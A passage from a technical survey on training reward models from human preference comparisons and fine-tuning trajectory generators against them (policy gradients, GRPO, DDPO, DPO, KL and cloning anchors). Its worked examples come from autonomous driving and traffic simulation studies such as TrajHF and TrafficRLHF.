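That argument works for choosing among finished outputs but fails when an action has uncertain results. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns nothing, while a risky action either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal probability. The risk is worth taking only if the win exceeds 10. Viewers who always prefer the larger reward would rank the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, whether the win was 9 or 11, so the ranking alone can't determine whether the agent should take the risk. Occasional disagreement among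 viewers helps because its frequency shows how far apart the outcomes are.

### Sums, averages and brief collisions

Some designs could average rewards over time instead of summing them. Two eight-second rollouts of 80 steps might be identical except that in one of them a car touches a cyclist for a single step. Suppose the reward model gives the collision step $-4$ and every other step 0. If it sums the rewards, the scores differ by 4, and it predicts that 98% of viewers will prefer the rollout without the collision. If it averages them, the scores differ by only 0.05, and it predicts 51%. It would have to give the collision step $-320$ to predict 98% by averaging.

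For clips of one fixed length, the two rules are mathematically equivalent, because the network could multiply all its outputs by 80. In practice, training usually discourages such extreme outputs, so an averaging model will probably underrate brief events. The rules are not equivalent when clips differ in length. A collision that lowers the average by 0.2 in a two-second clip would lower it by 0.05 in an eight-second one, but it would lower the sum by the same amount in both.

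Neither rule stops small faults from outweighing a large one. If slightly jerky driving is penalised 0.06 per step, a jerky but safe rollout loses 4.8 points and ranks below a smooth rollout with the collision. Few viewers would agree with that ranking. The network can correct it only by making the collision penalty even larger. Another solution is a reward model that gives some moments more weight than others. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes one such proposal from other researchers, a weighted sum of rewards that can depend on what happened earlier.

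Researchers can also tell viewers how to weigh behaviour over time. In one of Christiano's tasks, a robot arm reached for a dot, and viewers were told that staying at an intermediate distance for the whole clip was better than being near for a while and far for a while. A summed reward can express this rule if the penalty grows faster than the distance. With a squared penalty, for example, spending half the clip at distance 0 and half at distance 2 gives twice the total penalty of staying at distance 1.

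### The founding experiment

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. An agent practised in a simulation and learned from the rewards that a network predicted. A program sent pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour to a person to compare. The network kept training on the growing set of comparisons, which included the agent's new behaviour as it changed. The agent never received the task's true reward, which the researchers used only to measure how well it had learned.

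The researchers trained several reward networks, usually three, each on a different random sample of the labels. They averaged the networks' normalised outputs to get the reward and mostly showed people the pairs on which the networks' predictions differed most. This selection rule was rough, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human labels were usually a little less useful than labels that a program computed from the true reward, and on the worst task they were half as efficient. On a task with a four-legged robot, human labels worked better, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer an upright robot, which helped it learn to walk.

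Seven Atari games required more labels, and the results were less consistent. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents improved substantially on most games but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Q\*bert* the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game *Enduro* the agent beat ordinary reinforcement learning, because random exploration rarely leads to overtaking another car and people rewarded any progress towards doing so.

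The best-known result came from a task with no true reward to compare against. The researchers used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. They also used 800 comparisons to teach another robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a car in *Enduro* to stay level with other cars.

These well-known results have limited support. Each result with human labels on the robot and Atari tasks comes from a single training run, while the comparison curves average three or five runs. The researchers also provided the labels themselves for the backflip, the other new behaviours and two of the standard robot tasks. The backflip therefore shows that someone who understands the method can teach a behaviour that would be hard to define in code, but it is weaker evidence that an untrained labeller could.

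The study also tested whether comparisons work better than absolute scores. Christiano and colleagues had found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons of clips than consistent scores. In this experiment, however, a program provided the labels, which were either comparisons or the exact total reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the totals were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither format was consistently better. So comparisons can be easier to learn from even when the scores contain no human error. The test did not measure how much error people would add to the scores.

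In a further test, the researchers replaced the clips with single frames, and the robots learned much less from the same number of labels. Longer clips gave more information in total but less per frame. People needed some time just to understand what they were looking at, so viewing time grew in proportion to clip length only once clips passed a certain length. The researchers chose clips of about that length.

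### Marking progress within an episode

The DeepMind team could not easily use pairs of short clips. In its experiments, one player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions in a virtual house for five minutes, and another player, the solver, responds. The team had already trained a solver by imitating recordings of two people playing. Improving it with ordinary comparisons would have required viewers to choose between episodes with different rooms, conversations and tasks, which the team found difficult. Starting both episodes in the same way would only partly help, because they would diverge over several minutes.

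The raters therefore compared moments within the same episode. They scrolled through a recording and marked where the solver got closer to fulfilling the instruction or made a mistake. If the setter asked the solver to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, the raters gave a positive mark each for picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck, and a negative mark for picking up a different object. They made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 per episode, and usually only one person rated each episode.

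From these marks, Abramson and colleagues trained a network to estimate a utility $U_t$, a measure of how well the episode has gone up to time $t$. They called the method the inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model. For two moments $t_1 < t_2$ in the same episode, with $\sigma$ for the logistic function, the loss is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} -\ln \sigma(U_{t_2} - U_{t_1}) & \text{if there are only positive marks between them} \\ -\ln \sigma(U_{t_1} - U_{t_2}) & \text{if there are only negative marks between them} \\ C\,(U_{t_2} - U_{t_1})^2 & \text{if there are no marks between them} \end{cases}$$

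Training skips any pair of moments with both kinds of mark between them. The top two lines are the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, applied to two moments instead of two clips. The last line keeps the utility steady while nothing important happens, and $C$ sets how strongly it does so.

The reward for each step is the change in utility, $r_t = U_{t+1} - U_t$. With invented numbers, an episode with the duck might look like this:

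| Event | Mark | Utility afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction given | none | 0.0 | |
| Picks up the duck | positive | 1.2 | +1.2 |
| Drops it in the hall | negative | 0.1 | −1.1 |
| Picks it up again | positive | 1.2 | +1.1 |
| Puts it on the shelf | positive | 2.8 | +1.6 |

The rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial one, here 2.8. A solver that keeps picking up the duck and dropping it earns no net reward, as long as the utility returns to its earlier level with each drop. The team also trained a network to predict the marks and used its predictions directly as rewards of $+1$ and $-1$. The resulting agent performed better than the imitation agent but significantly worse than the one trained with utilities.

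In the main test, people gave the finished agent live instructions and judged whether it had carried out each one. It succeeded 89% of the time, significantly more often than the agent trained only by imitation. Abramson and colleagues also report this as a share of human solvers' success rate, but they give 93% in some places and 92% in others, and it is unclear which is right. The difference is minor, since the two figures imply human success rates of about 96% and 97%.

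The contribution of the human labels is clearer in a comparison with an agent that the team trained using hand-written programs, which checked for success on six simple tasks. That agent did well on those tasks but poorly on 162 scenarios taken from real interactions, where people judged the agent trained on human labels to be much better. The labels helped more with moving and handling objects than with answering questions.

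The team acknowledges that, with this format, raters tend to mark what is easy to see at the time, and the loss treats every mark as equally important. An agent may then avoid a step that usually looks like a mistake, such as moving an object out of the way, even when the task requires it. The trained agent also finished its tasks faster than the imitation agent, which is an advantage in an assistant but not necessarily in a realistic simulated person.

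### Do viewers judge outcomes or decisions?

Knox and colleagues think people judge a clip by more than what happens in it, so adding up its rewards can mispredict which clip they prefer. In their main example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car that was about to crash but escapes with a scrape. Only the second clip contains any damage, so its summed reward is lower, but most people would still prefer it because the driver did the right thing.

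Knox and colleagues propose that people judge regret, the amount by which the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most total reward that an agent can still expect from state $s$. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_T$ is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Bigl(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^*(s_T)\Bigr)$$

and the preference probability is a logistic function of the difference in regret. Take an agent that loses one point per step and stands five steps from its goal, so that $V^*(s_0) = -5$. Two steps towards the goal cost 2 points and leave 3 steps to go, for a regret of $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$. Two steps away from it also cost 2 points but leave 7 steps to go, for a regret of 4. Summed reward predicts that viewers will be split evenly between these clips. Regret predicts that 98% will choose the one that approaches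 the goal.

Knox and colleagues tested which model fits real choices by teaching people the rules of a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, including the dollar value of every outcome, and collecting their preferences. After removing participants who had not understood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model fit better, with an average loss on held-out answers of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. Neither model predicted individual answers well, since these losses mean that the regret model gave a typical answer a probability of about 57% and the summed-reward model about 54%.

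The researchers then used each model to learn a reward function from these answers. With fewer than about 100 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model usually did slightly better. The researchers had collected part of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without that part it did worse than driving at random.

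Regret also has drawbacks. It requires viewers to recognise good decisions, which is harder in an unfamiliar task. The training program must also re-estimate $V^*$ whenever the learned reward changes, and Knox and colleagues had to use an approximation even on their small grid. Summed reward is much simpler, and many existing methods build on it.

Defenders of summed reward can also point out that instructions affect how people answer. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." This asks for exactly what the summed-reward model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Knox's, tested whether such guidance works:

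- **Training:** Ten people who learned to compare summed rewards, and ten who learned to compare regret, both followed their assigned rule more closely than an untrained group did. In a new game, only the training in summed reward still had a clear effect.
- **Wording:** Nine people answered the question "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" Their choices moved slightly but significantly towards summed reward. Asking another nine which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect.

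In the new game, untrained people still followed regret more closely than people trained in summed reward followed summed reward. Regret therefore seems closer to what people do by default, at least in grid games. The groups were small, and training people to follow a model did not always help. Reward functions learned from the group trained in summed reward were worse than those learned from the untrained group.

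Mistaking regret for reward may also do limited damage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward (2023)* examines what happens when people choose by regret but researchers interpret their labels as summed reward, as most do. In the ideal case, the network learns a per-step score that is zero for the best action and negative for any other, plus an unknown constant. An agent that maximises this score still chooses the best actions if all runs have the same length. If lengths vary, the constant can again give the agent a higher total score for ending early or never finishing.

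The objection is much weaker for rollouts of the same traffic scene. They share a starting state, so $V^*(s_0)$ cancels, and the two models differ only in the value they assign to the final state. A rollout that stops half a second before an unavoidable crash is still a problem, because its summed reward leaves out the collision. But viewers asked about realism are not looking for the best possible decisions, so they may imagine how ordinary drivers would continue from the last frame. None of these experiments tested that kind of judgement.

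## Fine-tuning a generator against the reward

Fine-tuning against a trained reward model changes the generator's probabilities so that it produces high-scoring behaviour more often. A researcher could instead generate many rollouts of each scene and use the reward model to pick the best one, but that takes a lot of computing for every scene and doesn't improve the generator.

### The objective

Let $p_\theta(\tau \mid c)$ be the probability that the generator produces rollout $\tau$ from context $c$, and $p_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid c)$ the same probability under the reference model. The usual aim is to maximise the expected reward minus a KL penalty:

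$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\Bigl[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\bigl[R(\tau)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

$\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model. Suppose a driver waiting to turn left goes in 30% of the reference model's rollouts and waits in the rest, and the reward model gives 1 for going and 0 for waiting. Without a penalty, the best generator always goes. With $\beta = 0.5$, always going gives an objective of $1 - 0.5\ln(1/0.3) \approx 0.40$, not much more than the unchanged model's 0.30. The objective peaks at about 0.54, when the driver goes 76% of the time.

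This KL divergence has the opposite direction to the one in imitation learning, because the average is over the fine-tuned generator's own rollouts. It therefore heavily penalises adding behaviour that the reference model almost never produces, but only lightly penalises dropping behaviour that the reference model does produce. If 3% of the reference model's rollouts contain a bold overtaking manoeuvre, a generator that drops the manoeuvre and changes nothing else has a divergence of only $-\ln 0.97 \approx 0.03$.

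### The policy gradient

To improve $J$, the training program needs its slope with respect to the network's parameters $\theta$. The parameters don't change the score of any given rollout, only how often it occurs. Since $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \ln p_\theta$, the slope of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\tau \mid c) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(\tau \mid c)\bigr]$$

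The program can estimate the right-hand side by sampling rollouts, scoring them, and making each one more probable in proportion to its score. This is the policy gradient, and its simplest form is REINFORCE.

An autoregressive generator gives the log-probability directly. If it chooses a token $a_{t,i}$ for each road user $i$ at step $t$, given the shared history $h_t$, the probability of the rollout is the product of all those choices. Its logarithm is a sum, and the full gradient becomes

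$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[A(\tau)\sum_t \sum_i \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(a_{t,i} \mid h_t)\Bigr], \qquad A(\tau) = R(\tau) - \beta \ln\frac{p_\theta(\tau \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid c)} - b(c)$$

The middle term of $A$ comes from the KL penalty. The last term, $b(c)$, is a baseline, such as the average reward for that scene. Subtracting it makes the gradient estimate less noisy. It doesn't change the gradient on average, because the probabilities of all rollouts sum to one and so $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \ln p_\theta] = 0$. The result, $A$, is called the advantage.

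Suppose the program samples "go" for the driver at the junction, where "go" has probability 0.3, and the rollout has an advantage of 2. The network computes its probabilities from raw scores for the two tokens. The update pushes the score for "go" up with strength $2 \times (1 - 0.3) = 1.4$ and the score for "wait" down with the same strength. An advantage of $-2$ would reverse the two pushes.

A drawback of the policy gradient is that it scores many choices with one number. In a rollout with 30 cars making 80 moves each, a single collision lowers the probability of all 2,400 moves, including those of the 28 cars that had nothing to do with it. These undeserved changes cancel out only over many simulated rollouts. *PlannerRFT*, a method for fine-tuning driving planners, came with a purpose-built simulator that runs ten times faster than the standard one for its benchmark. The policy gradient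 also cannot reward behaviour that never occurs in the samples. If the reference model yields to a pedestrian once in 10,000 rollouts, yielding will probably never occur during fine-tuning.

### Four rollouts of one scene

One way to choose the baseline is to train a second network, a critic, to predict the reward. Li and colleagues decided against this for their driving planner. The planner is already competent when fine-tuning begins, so an untrained critic needs a warm-up period to catch up, and it brings more settings to tune. They instead use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The program samples $K$ outputs from the same context and measures each reward $r_k$ against the rest of the group:

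$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

With invented rewards for four rollouts of the left turn, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 1.77:

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for a gap and completes the turn | 2.0 | +0.85 |
| Waits a second longer, then turns | 1.5 | +0.57 |
| Hesitates halfway through | 1.0 | +0.28 |
| Turns into an oncoming car | −2.5 | −1.70 |

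The update makes the collision much less probable and the other three rollouts more probable. The hesitant rollout becomes more probable only because the collision was so much worse. In a group with three smooth turns, the same hesitant rollout would have a negative advantage.

Comparisons within a scene leave an unknown constant in its scores, and subtracting the mean removes it. Dividing by the standard deviation is harder to justify, because it discards the spread of the scores, which reflects how consistently people prefer one rollout to another. If four nearly identical rollouts score 0.92, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.89, their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A difference that viewers could barely detect then changes the generator about as strongly as a collision does. If all four scores are equal, the advantages are zero and the scores provide no training signal.

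### Denoising as a series of actions

A diffusion generator has no simple formula for the probability of a finished path, because countless noise sequences could lead to the same one. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Black and colleagues, avoids this problem by treating each step of noise removal as a decision. Its method, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), builds on a derivation by Fan and Lee from the same year. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) credits the idea to several groups working at about that time.

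At denoising step $t$, the state consists of the context $c$, the step number and the noisy path $x_t$. The action is the slightly cleaner path $x_{t-1}$. The reward is zero until the last step, when the reward model scores the clean path $x_0$.

The probability of each action is easy to calculate. The network's noise prediction determines a mean $\mu_\theta$ for the cleaner path, and the program adds fresh random noise of known size $\sigma_t$ to it. The action therefore follows a Gaussian distribution, with

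$$\ln p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\lVert x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

Summing over the $T$ denoising steps gives the same kind of gradient as before:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[A(x_0)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\Bigr]$$

Suppose that at one step the mean puts the end of a car's path 20.0 metres ahead, and random noise with $\sigma_t = 0.2$ moves it to 20.3. If the finished path is better than the group's average, the update moves the mean towards 20.3, with a strength of $0.3/0.2^2 = 7.5$ times the advantage. If the path is worse, the update moves the mean away from 20.3. The same random shift would produce a larger update if $\sigma_t$ were smaller, so the steps with the least noise can produce the most erratic updates. With no noise at a step, there is no probability to differentiate,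 so flow-matching generators, which normally follow a fixed route from the initial noise, need added randomness during this kind of training.

A planner can take ten denoising steps to produce one path before the car moves. If the reward model scores that path on its own, traffic never reacts to it, and the training isn't closed loop. In closed-loop training, the planner runs a separate series of denoising steps for each driving decision. *Score-Based Diffusion Policy Compatible with Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that the plain method is often unstable, and that an earlier design that nests denoising steps within driving decisions is more stable but only works with certain architectures.

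The plain estimator also wastes samples. Black and colleagues point out that it allows only one update per batch, because the samples must come from the current parameters. To reuse a batch, one can weight each denoising step by the ratio of its new probability to its old one and clip the ratio, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2. *HERO* (2024), a method that applies human feedback to an image generator, describes clipping as keeping the model close to its previous version. Many small updates can still move the model far from the reference model.

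Memory can also be a constraint, and in the experiments of *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) it limited the gradient to two denoising steps. Because the gradient is a sum over steps, a program can save memory by handling them one at a time. A path of a few waypoints also takes up far less memory than an image.

The more serious risk is that the generator ends up producing only a few high-scoring outputs. *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) aims to prevent this. *PlannerRFT* reports a related weakness in driving, where diffusion planners tuned by reinforcement learning struggle to generate several distinct manoeuvres.

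### Using the slope of the reward

A policy gradient treats the reward as a black box. But a reward model is a neural network, so a program can also calculate how its score would change if a waypoint moved slightly. If $x_0 = G_\theta(z, c)$ is the path that the generator produces from noise $z$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta R(x_0) = \Bigl(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}\Bigr)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial R}{\partial x_0}$$

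For a path of eight waypoints in the plane, each sample then yields 16 slopes instead of one score. If the path passes too close to a cyclist, the slopes can show which waypoints to move and in which direction, whereas with a policy gradient this has to be estimated from many random variations.

The method only works if every step from the parameters to the reward has a useful slope. *Pixel-wise RL on Diffusion Models* (2024) cites the lack of a useful slope as the reason for using policy gradients on images. In traffic, for example, a collision counter stays at zero as a car drifts towards a cyclist and then jumps to one, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Sampling motion tokens also breaks the chain, because a small change in a token's probability doesn't produce a small change in which token is chosen. In closed loop, the simulator must also be differentiable.

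Backpropagation through a diffusion generator needs memory for the whole chain of denoising steps, since each step depends on the last. Researchers can cut the chain short, which makes the gradients less accurate, or recompute parts of it, which takes more time. Precise gradients also make it easier to exploit errors in the reward model. If that model gives slightly higher scores to paths with a tiny zigzag, the gradients will push the generator toward zigzags, even if no random sample would have contained one.

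### Training on the pairs directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips both the reward model and the sampling of new rollouts. It relies on the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution $p^*$, for which

$$R(\tau) = \beta \ln \frac{p^*(\tau \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid c)} + \text{a constant for the scene}$$

So a generator's log-probabilities, compared with those of the reference model, can play the part of reward scores. For two rollouts of the same scene, the constant cancels out of the Bradley–Terry model. If a viewer preferred rollout $A$ to rollout $B$, the loss is

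$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\Bigl(\beta \ln \frac{p_\theta(A \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(A \mid c)} - \beta \ln \frac{p_\theta(B \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(B \mid c)}\Bigr)$$

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If training doubles the probability of $A$ and halves that of $B$, the loss with $\beta = 0.5$ falls to 0.41. But the loss is also 0.41 if the probability of $A$ halves and that of $B$ falls to an eighth of its original value. In that case, the preferred rollout has become less likely, and the lost probability has gone to rollouts that nobody compared, some of which may be worse than both.

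DPO takes little compute because it only needs the probabilities of existing rollouts under two models, with no simulator or critic. Diffusion generators need an approximation of these probabilities, usually based on how well each model predicts the noise in the two paths. *HY-Motion 1.0* trains its generator on human-labelled pairs in this way.

DPO is simpler, but its comparisons become outdated as the generator trains. People labelled rollouts from an earlier version, and after some training the generator may make quite different mistakes. A reward model can score those new mistakes immediately, though not always correctly. With DPO, someone has to label new pairs.

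### What holds the generator in place

Besides the KL penalty, researchers use several other anchors that protect against different kinds of damage. For a diffusion generator, the KL penalty is easy to compute at each denoising step. If the fine-tuned and reference models use the same noise level, it is the squared distance between their means, divided by $2\sigma_t^2$.

Li and colleagues use a behaviour-cloning loss instead. The name suggests imitation of human drivers, but the loss imitates the pretrained planner. The program samples sequences of denoising steps from a frozen copy and trains the new model to keep them probable:

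$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}} = -\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, o)\Bigr]$$

Here $o$ is the sensor data and the car's recent motion. Apart from a constant, this loss is the KL divergence from the reference model to the new one, the reverse of the usual direction, so it penalises dropped behaviour heavily, as the original imitation loss does. If fine-tuning reduces the bold overtaking manoeuvre from 3% of rollouts to 0.01%, the cloning loss rises by about 0.14, while the usual KL penalty rises by about 0.03 before multiplying by $\beta$.

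Cao and colleagues keep the original training loss during fine-tuning, which keeps the generator close to recorded human behaviour rather than to the pretrained model. This seems preferable when the pretrained model has faults, since staying close to that model would preserve them. But it requires access to the original data, and it conflicts with the reward wherever viewers dislike something that real drivers do.

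The simplest way to keep the model close to the original is to stop fine-tuning early. Li and colleagues keep the version of the model with the highest reward on validation scenes, which guards against memorising the training scenes. This doesn't help if the reward itself is wrong, because a model that exploits the reward would also score well on validation scenes.

### A planner tuned for assertive driving

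The first version of Li and colleagues' paper on their system, TrajHF, defines the problem in terms of human rankings of trajectories, but the training uses neither such rankings nor a reward model. Its reward is the distance to a path a human driver took, in recordings selected for an aggressive style.

People were involved mainly in selecting the recordings. The team first tried labelling driving styles by hand but found it inefficient. It then turned to moments when drivers had taken over from the automated system and sorted them into six classes, including "too aggressive" and "too conservative". These cases helped the team define rules and train models that find situations where driving style matters, such as overtaking in the opposite lane. Rules then pick out the key frames, where the driver's speed or direction changes, and inspectors check a random sample. The resulting set has 4,489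 clips with 78,041 frames. The largest pretraining set has 6 million samples from 487,812 clips.

The planner outputs eight waypoints covering four seconds. For each scene, the program generates eight paths, each in ten denoising steps, and compares them with the recorded path $x^{\text{gt}}$:

$$R(x_0, x^{\text{gt}}) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell(x_0, x^{\text{gt}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell(s_{\text{end}}, s^{\text{gt}}_{\text{end}})$$

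The function $\ell$ is the smooth L1 loss, which in its usual form grows with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones. The first term covers the whole path and the second only its end, $s_{\text{end}}$. The program converts the eight rewards into group-relative advantages, applies the policy gradient for denoising steps, and adds the cloning loss with a weight of $\alpha = 0.001$. Fine-tuning lasts 10 passes through the data, after 200 in pretraining. (As printed, the formula for the reinforcement loss lacks the minus sign it would need for minimisation, presumably a typing error.)

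This reward doesn't measure aggressiveness. Suppose the recorded driver overtakes a cyclist and ends up 32 metres ahead after four seconds. A path that overtakes faster and reaches 44 metres misses that endpoint by 12 metres, and so does a path that stays behind the cyclist and reaches 20 metres. Ignoring sideways errors, the two paths can earn about the same reward. Li and colleagues make a similar objection to displacement error to explain why they need human evaluators, yet their reward is closely related to it.

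The reward also favours narrow output. For squared errors, the expected distance from a fixed target $g$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x - g\rVert^2 = \lVert \mathbb{E}[x] - g\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2$$

The second part of the reward is the spread of the generated paths, so the planner can raise its reward by making its paths more alike, even if their average does not change. Because the reward is differentiable, Li and colleagues could have optimized it directly, without a policy gradient.

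### What the evaluators and the errors show

The team compared reinforcement tuning with supervised tuning, which continues the original training on the same aggressive recordings. Errors are in metres, averaged over each path.

| Test scenes | Model | Mean error | Error of closest path | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Original | 1.491 | 0.775 | 0.360 |
| Aggressive | Supervised | 1.252 | 0.725 | 0.392 |
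| Aggressive | Reinforcement | 1.124 | 0.876 | 0.255 |
| Normal | Original | 1.042 | 0.367 | 0.261 |
| Normal | Supervised | 1.232 | 0.691 | 0.319 |
| Normal | Reinforcement | 0.908 | 0.582 | 0.235 |

On the aggressive scenes, reinforcement tuning gave the lowest mean error but reduced diversity by 29%, and its closest path was further from the recording than the original model's. The mean error also fell on normal driving, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of better generalisation. The lower diversity explains at least part of this fall, since less varied paths tend to have a lower average error in any scene. The error of the closest path on normal driving rose by more than half.

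Human evaluation provides better evidence about style. For each of 199 clips, five professional annotators compared pairs of paths without knowing which model had produced them, and chose the path that better matched the required style. They rated the reinforcement-tuned model better than or equal to the original in 75% of cases, against 65% for the supervised model.

These figures count ties in favour of the tuned model, so an exact copy of the original would have scored 100%. Annotators preferred the original to the reinforcement-tuned model in 25% of cases and to the supervised one in 35%, but the figures don't separate the tuned models' wins from ties. The team also chose the 199 clips because the original model had clearly missed the desired style in them. The comparison between the two tuned models is fairer, since both learned from the same recordings. With 199 clips, the ten-point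 gap between them is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The annotators judged aggressiveness, which may be unrelated to realism.

The most useful result for anyone choosing an anchor comes from varying the weight of the cloning loss, tested on the aggressive scenes:

| Cloning weight $\alpha$ | Mean error | Error of closest path | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
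| 0.1 | 1.180 | 0.749 | 0.360 |
| 0.01 | 1.135 | 0.812 | 0.337 |
| 0.001 | 1.124 | 0.876 | 0.255 |
| 0.0001 | 1.125 | 0.906 | 0.255 |
| 0 | 1.130 | 0.913 | 0.249 |

With a weight of 0.1, the planner kept all of its original diversity and achieved 85% of the reduction in mean error that it achieved with 0.001. With 0.01, it achieved 97% of the reduction and lost only 6% of its diversity. Most of the diversity loss in the main experiment therefore came with almost no further reduction in mean error. The annotators rated only the model trained with 0.001, so it is unknown whether they would have found the more diverse versions less assertive.

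### The benchmark score

TrajHF's best-known number is a score of 94.0 on NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, against 91.3 for the next-best system in Li and colleagues' comparison. *S2Planner* (2026) explains how the test works. A simulated car follows the proposed path for four seconds while all other traffic replays its recorded motion. The score for each scene is

$$\text{score} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

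where NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. A path with perfect marks except 0.8 for progress scores $11/12 \approx 0.92$, while one with a mark of zero for collisions scores nothing.

There is no sign that preference tuning contributed to the 94.0. For this test, Li and colleagues did not pretrain on their company's recordings, and they attribute the result to the planner's architecture and to sampling and selection. The planner generated 100 candidate paths, and a separate scoring step rejected the unsuitable ones. The paper does not compare NAVSIM scores before and after fine-tuning on aggressive driving, although its conclusion cites the benchmark as evidence that TrajHF respects the constraints of safe planning. That claim is untested for the tuned model, which fine-tuning gives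 more incentive to drive into the opposite lane. The score is also no longer the highest, as *TerraTransfer++* (2026) reports 95.5 on the same benchmark and lists two other systems above 94.5.

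## A full case: realistic traffic from human preferences

Cao and colleagues applied all three stages to traffic simulation, from human labels to a fine-tuned generator. They presented the system, TrafficRLHF, at the robotics conference ICRA in 2024. No one else appears to have published the full procedure for realism in whole traffic scenes or replicated theirs, so the details of this one short paper matter a great deal.

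### From 500 scenes to a reward model

The rollouts came from CTG, a diffusion model presented in *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation*. Zhong, Rempe and colleagues (2022) trained it on nuScenes, which contains 5.5 hours of driving recorded in two cities. For each vehicle, CTG turns noise into a series of accelerations and turning rates over 100 denoising steps. The vehicle carries out the first few actions, and half a second later CTG plans again. A user can steer CTG with a rule. At every denoising step, CTG shifts the planned actions towards satisfying the rule, and at the end it keeps the best of several samples. Cao and colleagues generated their rollouts under the rule "no collision".

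Labellers chose the best of five rollouts for each of 500 training scenes. If they rejected all five, the recorded scene counted as the winner. Each scene gives four pairs, or five if the recorded scene wins, for a total of 2,000 to 2,500 preference labels. The paper does not report the number of labellers, how well they agreed, or how often they rejected all five rollouts.

The reward model reuses the design of CTG's encoder, the part that processes the map and the vehicles' recent motion, and adds a small network on top. The model scores each time step, and a rollout's score is the average of these scores. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss.

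This averaging is more of a problem because, according to the appendix, every layer of the added network, including the last, ends in a tanh function, which keeps the output between −1 and 1. The scores of two rollouts can differ by at most 2, so the model can never assign a preference a probability above about 88%, even when it compares ordinary traffic with a pile-up. A network without this limit could make up for the averaging by giving a collision an extreme score. Here, one bad step in 100 can lower the average by at most 0.02. The model can penalise a brief collision more heavily only by also lowering the scores of the steps that follow, which it can do because its input includes recent motion.

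Cao and colleagues set aside 400 labelled scenes for training and 100 for validation. As they added training scenes, accuracy soon levelled off while its variance grew. They took the growing variance as a possible sign of overfitting and chose the model trained on 200 scenes. The reward model behind the main results therefore seems to have learned from only about 200 human choices. Overfitting is a strange diagnosis, since more labels normally reduce it. Noise may have influenced the choice, because with only 100 validation scenes, an accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of about 4 points.

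### Fine-tuning CTG

The fine-tuning objective adds the reward to the generator's original training objective:

$$\tilde r = r + \alpha\, r_{\text{HF}}(S)$$

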